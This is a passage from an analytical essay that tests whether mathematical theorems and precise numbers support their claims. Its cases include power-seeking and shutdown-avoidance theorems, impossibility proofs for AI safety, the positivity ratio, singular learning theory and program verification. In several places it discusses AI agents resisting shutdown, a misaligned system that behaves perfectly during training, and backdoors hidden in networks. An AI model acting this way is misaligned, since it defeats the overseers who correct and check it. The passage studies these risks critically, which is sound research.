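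The idea is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome will do at least as well as one that can bring about only some outcomes, whatever its goal. Even so, Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, because it is unclear how hard it will be to train such tendencies out of AI systems.

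Turner became more critical than Tarsney. In May 2023 he added a note to his informal account, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main reason was that the account gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. He considered the 2022 paper more realistic on this point.

We can compare the assumptions with an AI agent built on a trained language model.

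| Assumption | The trained agent |
|---|---|
| It sees the complete state of its environment | It sees messages, files and the output of its tools, and has to guess the rest |
| It always acts optimally | It makes mistakes (the 2022 theorem allows for this) |
| It pursues the reward | Developers use reward to adjust it, and it may come to pursue something else |
| Every arrangement of the rewards is equally likely | Developers choose the rewards, and training favours some goals over others |
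| Shutdown is one outcome among many | This depends on how we divide up the outcomes |

The first two mismatches may not matter much, since an agent can value staying on without seeing everything or acting perfectly. The other three matter more because they affect the inference from what is true for most reward functions to what is probably true of this agent.

### Rice's theorem

Some mathematical arguments conclude that nobody can ever make AI safe, or at least check that it is. Many of them use a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

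The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose we had a checker that could always tell whether a program would delete a customer's files. To find out whether a program P halts, we could write another program that runs P in a sealed environment, where it can't touch the files, and deletes them once P has finished. The new program deletes the files if and only if P halts, so our checker would solve Turing's problem. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a construction like this in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) to argue that no algorithm can contain every possible superintelligent program.

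The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know" and is always right when it returns "safe". It also allows us to prove things about programs we have chosen. For example, a short proof can establish that a program that adds two numbers and stops will never delete anybody's files.

Developers can also choose a class of programs for which an algorithm can always answer the question. A typical language model performs a limited number of operations for each word or word fragment it produces, and its developers can limit the length of the output. If we also fix its random choices, we could in principle check whether it ever produces a certain sentence by trying every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments and prompts of 1,000 fragments, that means 10^5,000 prompts. The number of prompts makes this check impossible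 in practice, not Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes more relevant if the model can write and run arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, but developers can limit the programs and their memory too.

Gabriel de Melo and colleagues give an answer along these lines in *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025). They accept that we can't decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and propose building systems from operations already proved to be aligned and designing those systems to always halt.

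If a system always halts, we can learn what it does with a given input by running it. But if there is no limit on the inputs, this isn't enough to show that the system is safe on all of them. For example, suppose a program receives a number n, runs P in the sealed environment for n steps, and deletes the files if P has finished by then. The program always halts, yet it is safe for every n only if P never halts, so deciding whether it is safe means solving Turing's halting problem. A system can also do great harm before it halts. Melo and colleagues' proposal therefore depends heavily on the operations it starts from, and on somebody defining what it means for them to be aligned.

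### The alignment trap

Two papers by Jasper Yao try to prove that safety is impossible for neural networks in particular. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility", one of which is that the set of safe networks has measure zero. This means the set takes up no volume in the space that contains it, as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. A point chosen at random on the paper has zero probability of landing on the line.

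In the proof, a network's safety margin is the smallest distance between any input and the boundary where the network's decision changes. A network counts as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao notes that the margin changes continuously with the network's weights, then argues that an arbitrarily small adjustment to any safe network can push its margin below ε.

These two steps conflict. Suppose a fire alarm goes off when its sensor reads above a threshold w, and the sensor reads 20 in a normal room and 80 in a fire. The margin is the smaller of w − 20 and 80 − w. If the required margin ε is 10, every threshold from 30 to 70 is safe. At w = 50 the margin is 30, and moving w by 1 lowers it only to 29. An arbitrarily small change in w can break the requirement only when w is 30 or 70. Those two points have measure zero, but the whole safe set is an interval of length 40.

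The conclusion wouldn't follow even if every safe network had unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it. Every stretch of the number line, however short, contains fractions, for example, yet fractions take up none of the line's length.

Yao also reports an experiment with 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, of which 186, or about one in 270, had less than a 1 percent chance of causing harm. Yao presents this result as support for the claim that the safe set has measure zero, although the experiment's standard for safety is looser than the theorem's. If the safe set had measure zero, a random sample should almost certainly contain no safe policies.

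Even if the safe set had measure zero, training could still reach it. Yao concludes that it almost never would, because a typical path through a space of many dimensions misses any set that is thin enough, and he takes the safe set's thinness as an axiom. But training doesn't follow a typical path. A marble rolling into a dip settles at the bottom, a single point with no area, because the slope leads there. Whether training leads to safety depends on what developers reward and how well they measure it, so the size of the safe set alone can't determine it. Getting close may also be enough, and the region within a millimetre of a line does have an area.

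The inference from "measure zero" to "unattainable" would also imply that nobody could ever have trained a network on a computer. Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits, so they can store only finitely many networks of a given size, and any finite set has measure zero.

Another pillar compares the number of safe policies with the number of possible ones. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 situations, and a policy answers "yes" or "no" in each, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 policies. Yao assumes that exactly one of them is safe. But if only two situations are dangerous, each with one safe answer, and either answer is safe in the other 14, then a quarter of the policies are safe.

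The result about verification is much stronger. Yao shows how to turn any logical formula into a policy that is safe if and only if the formula is true for every possible input. Checking such policies is therefore as hard as checking formulas, and most computer scientists believe that no method can check every formula quickly. Yao argues that the worst case matters even though it may be rare, because a capable AI system will search for unusual situations where its safeguards fail. But this argument is about the worst *inputs* to a policy, while the theorem is about the worst *policies*. The theorem is more relevant when someone deliberately builds a network that is hard to check, for instance to hide a backdoor. Developers who want to check their own network can try to build one that is easy to check.

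### Dense catastrophes

Yao (2025) returns to catastrophe theory in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*. A family of functions is a universal approximator if, for any continuous function, some member of the family comes as close to it as we like. Neural networks have this property. Yao argues that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, meaning that every region, however small, contains one. He also argues that networks can approximate these functions and must do so to be useful, and he concludes that every useful network is dense with catastrophic failures.

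Hassler Whitney, whose work on singularities came before Thom's, found that the singular points of a typical smooth map from one plane to another lie on smooth curves of folds, with isolated cusps along them. This is close to the opposite of the first step, which Yao attributes to him. The bright curves in a coffee cup are made of such folds and cusps, and they leave most of the surface uncovered.

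The second step confuses what a family of functions can do with what one member does. Polynomials are also universal approximators on any closed interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but the polynomial x^2 has no hidden catastrophes.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed very slightly to make a network give a wildly different answer. They are a serious problem, but they don't show that real tasks are themselves catastrophic, as Yao infers in arguing that useful networks must be unstable. If a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change that no person would notice, the right answer is still "panda", so the correct function is stable there and the network has failed to learn it.

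The paper also calculates how common catastrophes are in networks made of ReLU units, which output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. It counts every input near the point where a unit switches on as catastrophic. At that point the unit's slope changes, but its output doesn't jump. Two such units can even be combined to compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x,

which is a straight line. Both units switch at 0, so the paper's method would find a catastrophe at 0 in the function f(x) = x.

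Yao calculates that, by this standard, the greatest safe complexity for a network in one example is about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters. Even a network with a single neuron is tens of thousands of times too complex. He takes this as evidence that no useful network can be safe, but a definition of safety that excludes every network can't help us tell a dangerous one from a harmless one. Yao also concedes that random inputs rarely trigger failures in practice, because the data networks usually receive occupy only a small part of the input space. The important question is therefore how a network behaves on unusual and adversarial inputs, which people have to investigate for each system.

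### The assumptions test

In all these cases, the assumptions test is to check whether each of the theorem's hypotheses, including those in its definitions, is true of the actual system. We use the transfer test to check whether a theorem from one field applies in another. We also need the assumptions test for theorems written about AI from the start, because words such as "agent", "network" and "safe" can make a theorem seem to describe systems that it doesn't.

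As with the transfer test, a theorem's conclusion may still be true when one of its conditions fails, and AI agents may well resist shutdown. But the theorem is then no longer a reason to believe the conclusion, unless someone can show that a small departure from the condition makes only a small difference. The 2022 paper on retargetable agents gave a result of this kind, showing that the tendency doesn't depend on perfect optimisation.

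Theorems about idealised systems can still be very useful. The parity theorem showed designers what to change, since a single-layer perceptron can compute parity only if it has units that take input from the whole image or is given more layers. Rice's theorem is a good reason to decide what we want to prove about a program before writing it, instead of hoping to check any program afterwards.

An idealised theorem can also refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Some researchers had suggested that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine machines have human instincts. The warehouse robot has no instincts, but its best option is to stay switched on for four of the six arrangements of its rewards.

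## Numbers with and without a measurement behind them

People tend to assume that an exact figure comes from a measurement. In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed in *American Psychologist* that people flourish if they have at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one, and stop flourishing above 11.6346. They said the same limits apply to individuals, couples and groups of any size. In her popular book on the subject, Fredrickson promised readers a "3-to-1 ratio" that would change their lives. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, counted 322 scholarly citations of the 2005 paper and explained why both figures are meaningless.

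### Where 2.9013 came from

The figure comes from a model of heated fluid. If we heat a layer of fluid from below, warm fluid rises, cool fluid sinks, and the layer may begin to circulate. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a deliberately simplified model of this:

dX/dτ = σ(Y − X)

dY/dτ = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dτ = XY − bZ

X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature, τ is rescaled time, and σ, b and r are constants. r measures how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. When σ is 10 and b is 8/3, steady circulation becomes unstable once r exceeds 470/19, or about 24.7368. The motion is then chaotic, meaning it never settles down or repeats.

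Losada had studied 60 business teams of eight people during hour-long meetings, while observers behind one-way mirrors classified what they said. He counted correlations between the members' behaviour, which he called "nexi". The best teams averaged 32, the middling ones 22 and the worst 18. Losada used this count as r. In 2004 he and Emily Heaphy added a formula for the ratio of positive to negative remarks:

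ratio = (r − i − 1)/b,

where i is 16, a starting value in Losada's computer simulations. Fredrickson and Losada then equated chaos with flourishing, because both are flexible and avoid repetition. Putting the boundary of chaos into the formula gives (24.7368 − 17)/(8/3), which is 2.9013.

Equations like Lorenz's give the rate at which something changes, based on its present state. Brown and colleagues say that anyone applying them to people should first define the variables precisely and have reasons to think that they change smoothly, with little randomness or outside influence, and in a way that depends only on their present values. The modeller then has to justify the particular equations and constants. Guessing the equations is also legitimate, provided that the variables are well defined and strong data confirm the guess.

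Losada did neither. His papers contain no record of his three variables changing over time, and the graphs he presented as the emotional lives of teams are simulations of Lorenz's fluid with new labels. He also argued that fluid dynamics suits teams because good ones work in a "buoyant" atmosphere and bad ones in a "viscous" one, an argument the neutral-name test would have ruled out.

The constants are arbitrary too. Lorenz took σ = 10 from Barry Saltzman, who had chosen it in 1962 for convenience. Brown and colleagues suggest that he might have chosen a different number if people didn't count in tens. The starting value i shouldn't matter, because a chaotic Lorenz system ends up in the same long-run pattern from almost any starting point. But both i and σ make a large difference to the formula.

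| σ | i | "Critical" ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 2.90 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.90 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.40 |

Counting nexi is no more reliable. Losada counted correlations that were statistically significant at the 0.001 level, without naming the statistical test or explaining why he chose that level. A looser level would have given him more nexi and a different r. Brown and colleagues infer that a nexus is a link from one team member to another, so a team of eight can have at most 8 × 7 = 56. A couple could then have at most two, and the formula would give them a ratio of (2 − 17)/(8/3), or about −5.6, which is impossible because a ratio of positive to negative emotions can't be negative.

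The upper limit rests on another mistake. It corresponds to an r of about 48.03, where Fredrickson and Losada apparently thought chaos ended. Chaos actually continues until r is at least about 200, interrupted by many bands of regular motion, most of them narrow. If chaos meant flourishing, people would stop and start flourishing many times as their ratio rose.

### What the correction left standing

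Nick Brown was a part-time master's student when he noticed these problems. Sokal (2015), in *Physics envy in psychology*, reproduces the November 2011 email in which Brown told him that nobody was likely to publish such criticism from a student without credentials. Brown, Sokal and the psychologist Harris Friedman submitted their paper to *American Psychologist* in July 2012. The journal rejected it within ten days, then reversed its decision three hours after they appealed to the editor-in-chief.

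The journal published the critique a year later, along with Fredrickson's reply, *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios* (2013). She wrote that she lacked the expertise to defend Losada's mathematics, and that he had chosen not to respond. She now preferred to say "higher is better, within bounds." She and Losada then withdrew the model and the predictions based on it, but not the rest of the paper. By then the paper had 360 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn*. Losada's 2004 paper with Heaphy later received an expression of concern, as Retraction Watch's *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern* reported.

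Fredrickson still thought a tipping point was worth looking for. In two groups of students who had reported their emotions daily for 28 days, those classed as flourishing had average ratios of 3.2 and 3.4, and the others 2.3 and 2.1. She noted that these averages lie on either side of 2.9. But that doesn't show that anything special happens at 2.9, just as average heights of 195 centimetres for basketball players and 175 for other people wouldn't show that anything special happens at 185.

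*The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2014) points out that the researchers had sorted the students into only two groups, so the data couldn't distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise. Using the published averages and test statistics, the paper estimates that about 36 percent of the students who weren't flourishing had ratios above 2.9013. If the threshold were real, almost none of those students should have had ratios that high.

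Fredrickson also cited a study of 595 retail employees in Portugal. Supervisors' ratings of their creativity rose with the employees' positivity ratio up to 3.6 and then fell. Much of this curve comes from the choice of scale. Ratios of 1, 3 and 9 mean that 50, 75 and 90 percent of a person's emotions are positive. If creativity rises steadily with the percentage, it will seem to level off when plotted against the ratio. When Brown and colleagues replotted the data using the percentage, the relation was almost a straight line.

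The ratio also depends on the questionnaire. Fredrickson observed that the Portuguese study and another had restricted the range of possible ratios by using seven-point and four-point rating scales. She concluded that nobody could yet say exactly where the benefits of positivity peak. That is fair, but it also counts against any universal threshold, because a law of human emotion can't depend on how many points a rating scale has. Another study she cites found that even middle-aged and older people in poor mental health had average ratios of 3 or more.

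There is reasonable evidence that people with more positive emotions tend to do better, although it doesn't always show which causes which. Only the exact thresholds depended on Lorenz's equations, and those thresholds made the paper seem like a breakthrough.

### Huntington's equations

The political scientist Samuel Huntington used equations without giving any figures. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), he argued that developing countries become unstable when education, cities and mass media raise people's expectations faster than the economy and government can satisfy them. He called the first of these changes social mobilisation and summarised the argument like this:

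social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration

social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation / political institutionalisation = political instability

The mathematician Neal Koblitz attacked these equations in his 1981 essay "Mathematics as Propaganda". He asked what units the quantities had and whether ordinary algebra applied to them. If it does, the equations imply the strange claim that a country's social mobilisation equals the product of its economic development, mobility opportunities, political institutionalisation and political instability.

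Another mathematician, Serge Lang, took up this criticism when the US National Academy of Sciences considered Huntington for membership. Lang also objected that Huntington had classed apartheid South Africa as a "satisfied" society. The Academy turned Huntington down in 1986 and again in 1987.

Herbert Simon, who had won the Nobel prize in economics, defended Huntington and debated Koblitz in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1988. Simon argued that mathematics can express ordinal relations as well as measured quantities. Ordinal relations concern only whether one thing is greater or less than another. On this reading, the first equation means that frustration rises with mobilisation and falls with economic development. Together, the three equations imply that instability should rise with mobilisation and fall with each of the other three causes, as long as everything else stays the same.

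Simon was right about this, and an ordinal claim can turn out to be wrong. If two countries differed only in mobilisation and the more mobilised one were more stable, that would be evidence against the claim. But division depends on more than the order of the scores. Suppose we score country A at 4 for mobilisation and 2 for development, and country B at 9 and 6. Dividing mobilisation by development gives A a frustration of 2 and B a frustration of 1.5. If only the order of the mobilisation scores means anything, we can replace them with their squares, 16 and 81. Frustration is then 8 in A and 13.5 in B, so B is now more frustrated.

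The ordinal reading therefore doesn't settle what happens when mobilisation and development rise together, which is the usual situation in a modernising country and the one Huntington most wanted to explain. We need scales on which we can compare their growth to say that one has outpaced the other. Without such scales, the equations support only claims that one quantity "rises with" or "falls with" another, and those words would have expressed the claims without suggesting that the quantities can be divided.

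Lang's example of South Africa raises a different problem, which is that a score can be reproducible and still be wrong. Researchers can build an index of satisfaction from national statistics, and anyone who uses the same statistics will get the same score. But average income, for instance, doesn't show who receives it. If an index rates the population of South Africa under apartheid as satisfied, it has failed on a case where people had good independent reasons to know better.

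### An equation about nothing

Koblitz's charge of propaganda assumes that equations impress people who don't understand them. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this on 200 American adults recruited online, all of whom had postgraduate degrees and had read research reports before. Each rated the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

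For each participant, Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper about reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned such effects or anything the symbols could stand for. On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other.

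| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The effect is modest, since individual differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points. Too few people had medical degrees to tell whether the equation affected their ratings. Experience reading research reports didn't seem to help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

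Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training can't judge an equation, so they give it the benefit of the doubt. As he points out, he didn't test this explanation, and people with science degrees may differ from the others in some other way. In a related experiment, Weisberg and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. This suggests that the difference comes from knowing the particular subject.

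Eriksson's experiment gives some support to Schwartz's remark about absurdities in uniform, at least for readers outside the sciences. The participants saw only an abstract and had no reason to study the equation. A reviewer with more time might do better, although *American Psychologist* accepted the positivity ratio paper.

### Singular learning theory

Distrusting every number with difficult mathematics behind it would also be a mistake. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, also assigns a number to something that sounds vague, the complexity of what a neural network has learned. Researchers now use it to study how networks develop during training.

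Training adjusts a neural network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the data. Statisticians traditionally measure a model's complexity by counting its adjustable parameters, written d. This works for regular models, in which each parameter has its own separate effect. But in a neural network, many different settings of the weights often produce the same behaviour, so the count can greatly overstate the network's complexity.

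Consider two models with two weights each. The loss of the first is w1² + w2², so the only best setting is the point where both weights are zero. The loss of the second is w1²w2², which is zero whenever *either* weight is zero. Its best settings form two lines that cross. (Thom's list of catastrophes has no such potential on it, because it isn't generic in his sense.)

If both weights are limited to values between −1 and 1, the possible pairs form a square. For the first model, the part of this square with a loss below 0.01 is a disc with radius 0.1 and an area of about 0.031. For the second, it is a cross-shaped region with an area of about 1.32. Lowering the loss limit to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the cross's area by a factor of only about 6. As the limit gets smaller, the factor by which each further hundredfold reduction shrinks the cross approaches 10, the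 square root of 100.

The area shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where ε is the limit and λ is the learning coefficient, apart from a slowly changing logarithm in the second case. So λ is 1 for the first model and 1/2 for the second. In a regular model with d parameters, the region is a d-dimensional ball (perhaps squashed) whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. The second model has two parameters, but by this measure it is as simple as a regular model with one.

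Watanabe showed why this exponent matters to a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it with each new example. After n examples, a solution's free energy is approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at that solution. The lower the free energy, the more the learner believes in that solution. The first term is the cost of predicting badly. The second arises because weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n fit the data noticeably worse, so the learner soon abandons them. The weights that remain occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is λ log n. (Friston's variational free energy is an upper bound on a quantity of the same kind.)

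*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to show how a learner can prefer a simple solution to a more accurate one. Suppose the accurate solution's loss is 0.01 lower but its λ is 10 higher. The learner prefers the simple solution while 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which is true until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and then prefers the accurate one.

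Common sense already suggests that a learner with little data should keep to simple ideas. But we couldn't work out from common sense alone when the learner should switch, or that we should measure simplicity by λ rather than by the number of weights, so the formula passes the removal test.

### Estimating λ

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, but there is a way to estimate it around one particular solution. Researchers call the result the local learning coefficient. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed the method now in use. It starts from the trained weights and takes many small random steps, with a tendency to move towards lower loss and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

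λ ≈ (n/log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start).

If many directions around the solution are flat, the walk can move some distance without raising the loss, and the estimate is low. With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives a λ of about 72.

This procedure could also produce precise but meaningless numbers, so it matters that researchers have tested it on networks where they know the answer. Deep linear networks multiply their input by several tables of weights, one after another, and do nothing else. The smallest one multiplies a number by w1 and then by w2. If the right answer is always zero, its loss is proportional to w1²w2², which is the example above. Miki Aoyagi derived exact values of λ for deep linear networks in general, and Lau and colleagues found that their estimates came close to these values in networks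 with up to 100 million parameters.

The networks inside language models are not linear, and no exact values are available for them, so the check doesn't extend to them directly. The estimate also depends on settings such as the step size and the strength of the pull, so two researchers can get different numbers for the same network. It is safer to compare estimates made with the same settings, for instance at different points in one training run.

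Several experiments suggest that such comparisons are informative. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used changes in λ to identify stages in the training of small language models. The models first learned which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and finally more complex skills such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. In 2025 Urdshals and colleagues found that estimates of λ for a family of language models closely tracked how far the models could be compressed before performance suffered. This supports the comparisons because compression measures complexity in a different way.

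Carroll and colleagues tested something closer to the free energy formula. They trained networks to work out the linear rule connecting pairs of numbers and use it to predict the next number. A network could learn a general method or memorise the particular rules used in training. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe it, training first approached the general method, which had a lower estimated λ, and then moved to memorisation, which had a higher one. The order could have been the reverse, but it was the one we would expect if the number of training steps played the same role as the number of examples in the formula.

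In 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet trained a network to judge whether the brackets in a sequence balance, a task on which more than one method gets every training example right. By changing the mix of training data to alter each method's λ, they could select which method the network learned.

### Skalse's objection and the missing links to safety

In a 2023 essay, "My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory", the alignment researcher Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise to examples they haven't seen. The formula implies that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a small λ, but not that these solutions are good, because λ depends on how a network's weights translate into behaviour. An engineer could design a network in which a huge range of weights produces an absurd rule and only a few settings produce a sensible one. The same mathematics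 would apply, and the network would tend to learn the absurd rule.

Defenders largely accepted that it still needs explaining why real networks give useful solutions a small λ. They replied that λ is a good tool for investigating this because it depends on both the network's design and the data, and some hoped to connect it with the length of the simplest program that does the same job. Their reply seems reasonable. Skalse's objection is strong against anyone who claims the theory has already explained generalisation, but it doesn't show that λ measures nothing.

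An equally important problem for AI safety is that developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily find the weights that Bayesian updating would make most probable. Carroll's experiment is evidence that the two methods can behave alike in a small network on one task, but nobody has proved that they do in general.

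The link between λ and a system's goals is weaker still. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that aligned behaviour may be complicated, because human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, and that training could settle on a simpler and more dangerous shortcut. They call the theory a proof of concept for this worry. To show that the worry applies to a capable system, researchers would have to measure λ for aligned and misaligned solutions in that system, and they would first have to know which solutions were which.

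Suppose two solutions have the same loss, as they would if a misaligned system behaved perfectly throughout training. The L terms in the formula then cancel, and the odds in favour of the simpler solution (the one with the smaller λ) grow in proportion to n raised to the difference in λ. If the difference is 1, the odds are roughly a thousand to one after a thousand examples and a million to one after a million. More data of the same kind would strengthen the preference for the simpler solution, whether it was aligned or misaligned.

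A small λ does not by itself show that a system is safe, because a harmful goal can be simple. A sudden change in λ may help researchers decide when to look inside a network, but they would still have to find out what the network had learned. No one has shown that developers can use λ to keep a frontier model safe, although the experiment with brackets is a reason to keep trying.

### The measurement test

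The measurement test is to ask for a procedure that would give different people the same value, and then to try it on a case where we already know the answer. For example, we trust a new thermometer partly because it reads 0 degrees in melting ice. Losada's count of nexi fails the test because nobody else could repeat it from his description. Agreement isn't enough, though, because anyone with access to Gartree's records could have repeated Zeeman's measurement of tension and made the same mistake about a flu outbreak.

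The measurement procedure must be precise enough to support the claim. If Huntington claimed only that more frustrated countries are less stable, people would have to agree on which of two countries is more frustrated, but they wouldn't need a unit of frustration. Someone who claims a threshold of 2.9013 needs to be able to tell 2.90 from 2.91. For a claim that λ rose during training, it may be enough that the rise appears under every sensible choice of settings.

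Constants deserve the same attention as variables. We can measure a hinge's stiffness before using it to predict when two rods will buckle, and Fitts found his constants by timing people's hand movements. Losada's σ and b came from a paper about fluids and his i from a simulation, and no observation of people could have corrected them.

A number can pass the test without being important. We can measure people's shoe sizes very reliably and learn little about their honesty. The local learning coefficient passes for deep linear networks and has indirect support in small language models. Most measures proposed in alignment research have less evidence behind them. We would still need to test it on systems that we already know to be safe or unsafe before using it to conclude that a system is safe.

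## Proofs about programs and proofs about AI systems

Even when all of a theorem's conditions hold, it may not establish what people needed to know. Computer scientists argued about this problem long before anyone tried to prove an AI system safe, because they wanted guarantees for ordinary software. Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program should do.

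*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) reports that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each verified a small program in the 1940s. Their method, which Robert Floyd later generalized, is to find a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the program keeps true. Suppose two accounts hold £100 between them, and a program makes transfers that always add to one account exactly what they take from the other. The total is still £100 after any number of transfers. This two-line argument covers more runs than anyone could test.

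### The case against verification

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read the proof, explain it to each other, find new proofs and use the result. This process also catches mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. But they argued that nobody would read and discuss a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program in this way, and that any change to the program might require a new proof.

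They also argued that somebody has to get from people's informal requirements to a formal program, and that no proof can cover that step. They added that a proof that a program matches its specification is worth little unless people wrote the two independently. If a programmer adjusts the specification whenever the program fails to meet it, the two will eventually agree, whatever the program does.

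De Millo and colleagues wrote that even if a programmer did one day receive the message "VERIFIED", he still wouldn't know to what extent his program was "reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe", and he might remove safeguards that he now thought unnecessary. They saw a parallel between the *Titanic* and Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, whose designers had already left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected verified programs not to have any.

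The paper delighted some readers. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that it was the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since 1973, and that it had explained why he shouldn't look for proofs that his programs were correct. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later complained that the paper had compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them.

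The argument about boredom was the weakest, because a computer can check a long proof however tedious it is. De Millo and colleagues thought automatic verification was out of the question, partly because some short mathematical statements have impossibly long proofs. Like Rice's theorem, that result concerns the worst cases, and programmers can choose to write programs that are easier to verify. The objections about specifications were much stronger, and they would still apply with a better proof checker.

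### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). We can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can guarantee what a program running on a computer will do, because that is a physical process. For example, we can prove that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that a particular calculator will display 4, because its battery may be flat.

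Ten computer scientists replied furiously in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticising the editors for publishing it. They said nobody in the field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten", compared them to religious zealots, and said he was attacking views he had found in the work of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the field's founders. The editor-in-chief, Peter Denning, answered that four reviewers had examined the article and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

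The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Fetzer accepted what he called relative verification, which means proving that a system will work if certain assumptions about the machine are true. His critics accepted that proofs have limits. They mainly disputed whether anyone had promised more than relative verification, and at least one advertiser had.

### VIPER

A British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses where a fault could kill people, such as aircraft and medical instruments. A 1988 advertisement said that it had "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". NASA hired an American company, Computational Logic, to review the work. One of the ten signatories of the letter against Fetzer worked there, so the company was unlikely to be hostile to verification. But Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded in *Report on the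 Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* that claims of a formal verification were "unfounded".

The designers had described the chip at four levels of detail, from the instructions a programmer uses down to the logic gates. A full proof would have linked the top level to the bottom. Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, linked the top two levels in a computer-checked proof with more than a million elementary steps. She also found errors in the second level that invalidated an earlier proof done by hand. But she never completed a proof that reached the third level. At the bottom level, the designers had tested the gates with more than 6,000 input patterns, without proving that these covered every case.

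Finishing the proof would not have been enough, because the top-level specification left out some of the behaviour that mattered most. VIPER was supposed to halt if its memory took too long to respond, but the specification had no notion of time, so nobody could use it to prove that the chip would halt. It also defined addition as an operation on strings of 32 bits without stating how those strings represent positive and negative numbers, so a programmer could not have proved from it that her program added two such numbers correctly.

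John Kershaw, who led the project, conceded Fetzer's point in his foreword to the NASA report. He wrote that physical devices wear out and that "no amount of formal logic can guarantee immunity". His team had put almost as much effort into protecting the system against breakdowns as into getting the design right. For example, two later VIPER chips could run as a pair and halt if their results differed. This was a sensible response to Fetzer and the opposite of what De Millo and colleagues had feared.

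### Why CompCert worked

The best evidence for verification came from a test of compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They gave each program to several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This is a majority vote like Condorcet's, and here the compilers' errors seem to have been independent, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake.

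Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in the widely used compiler LLVM and 79 in its rival GCC. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes translated a valid program wrongly without giving any warning.

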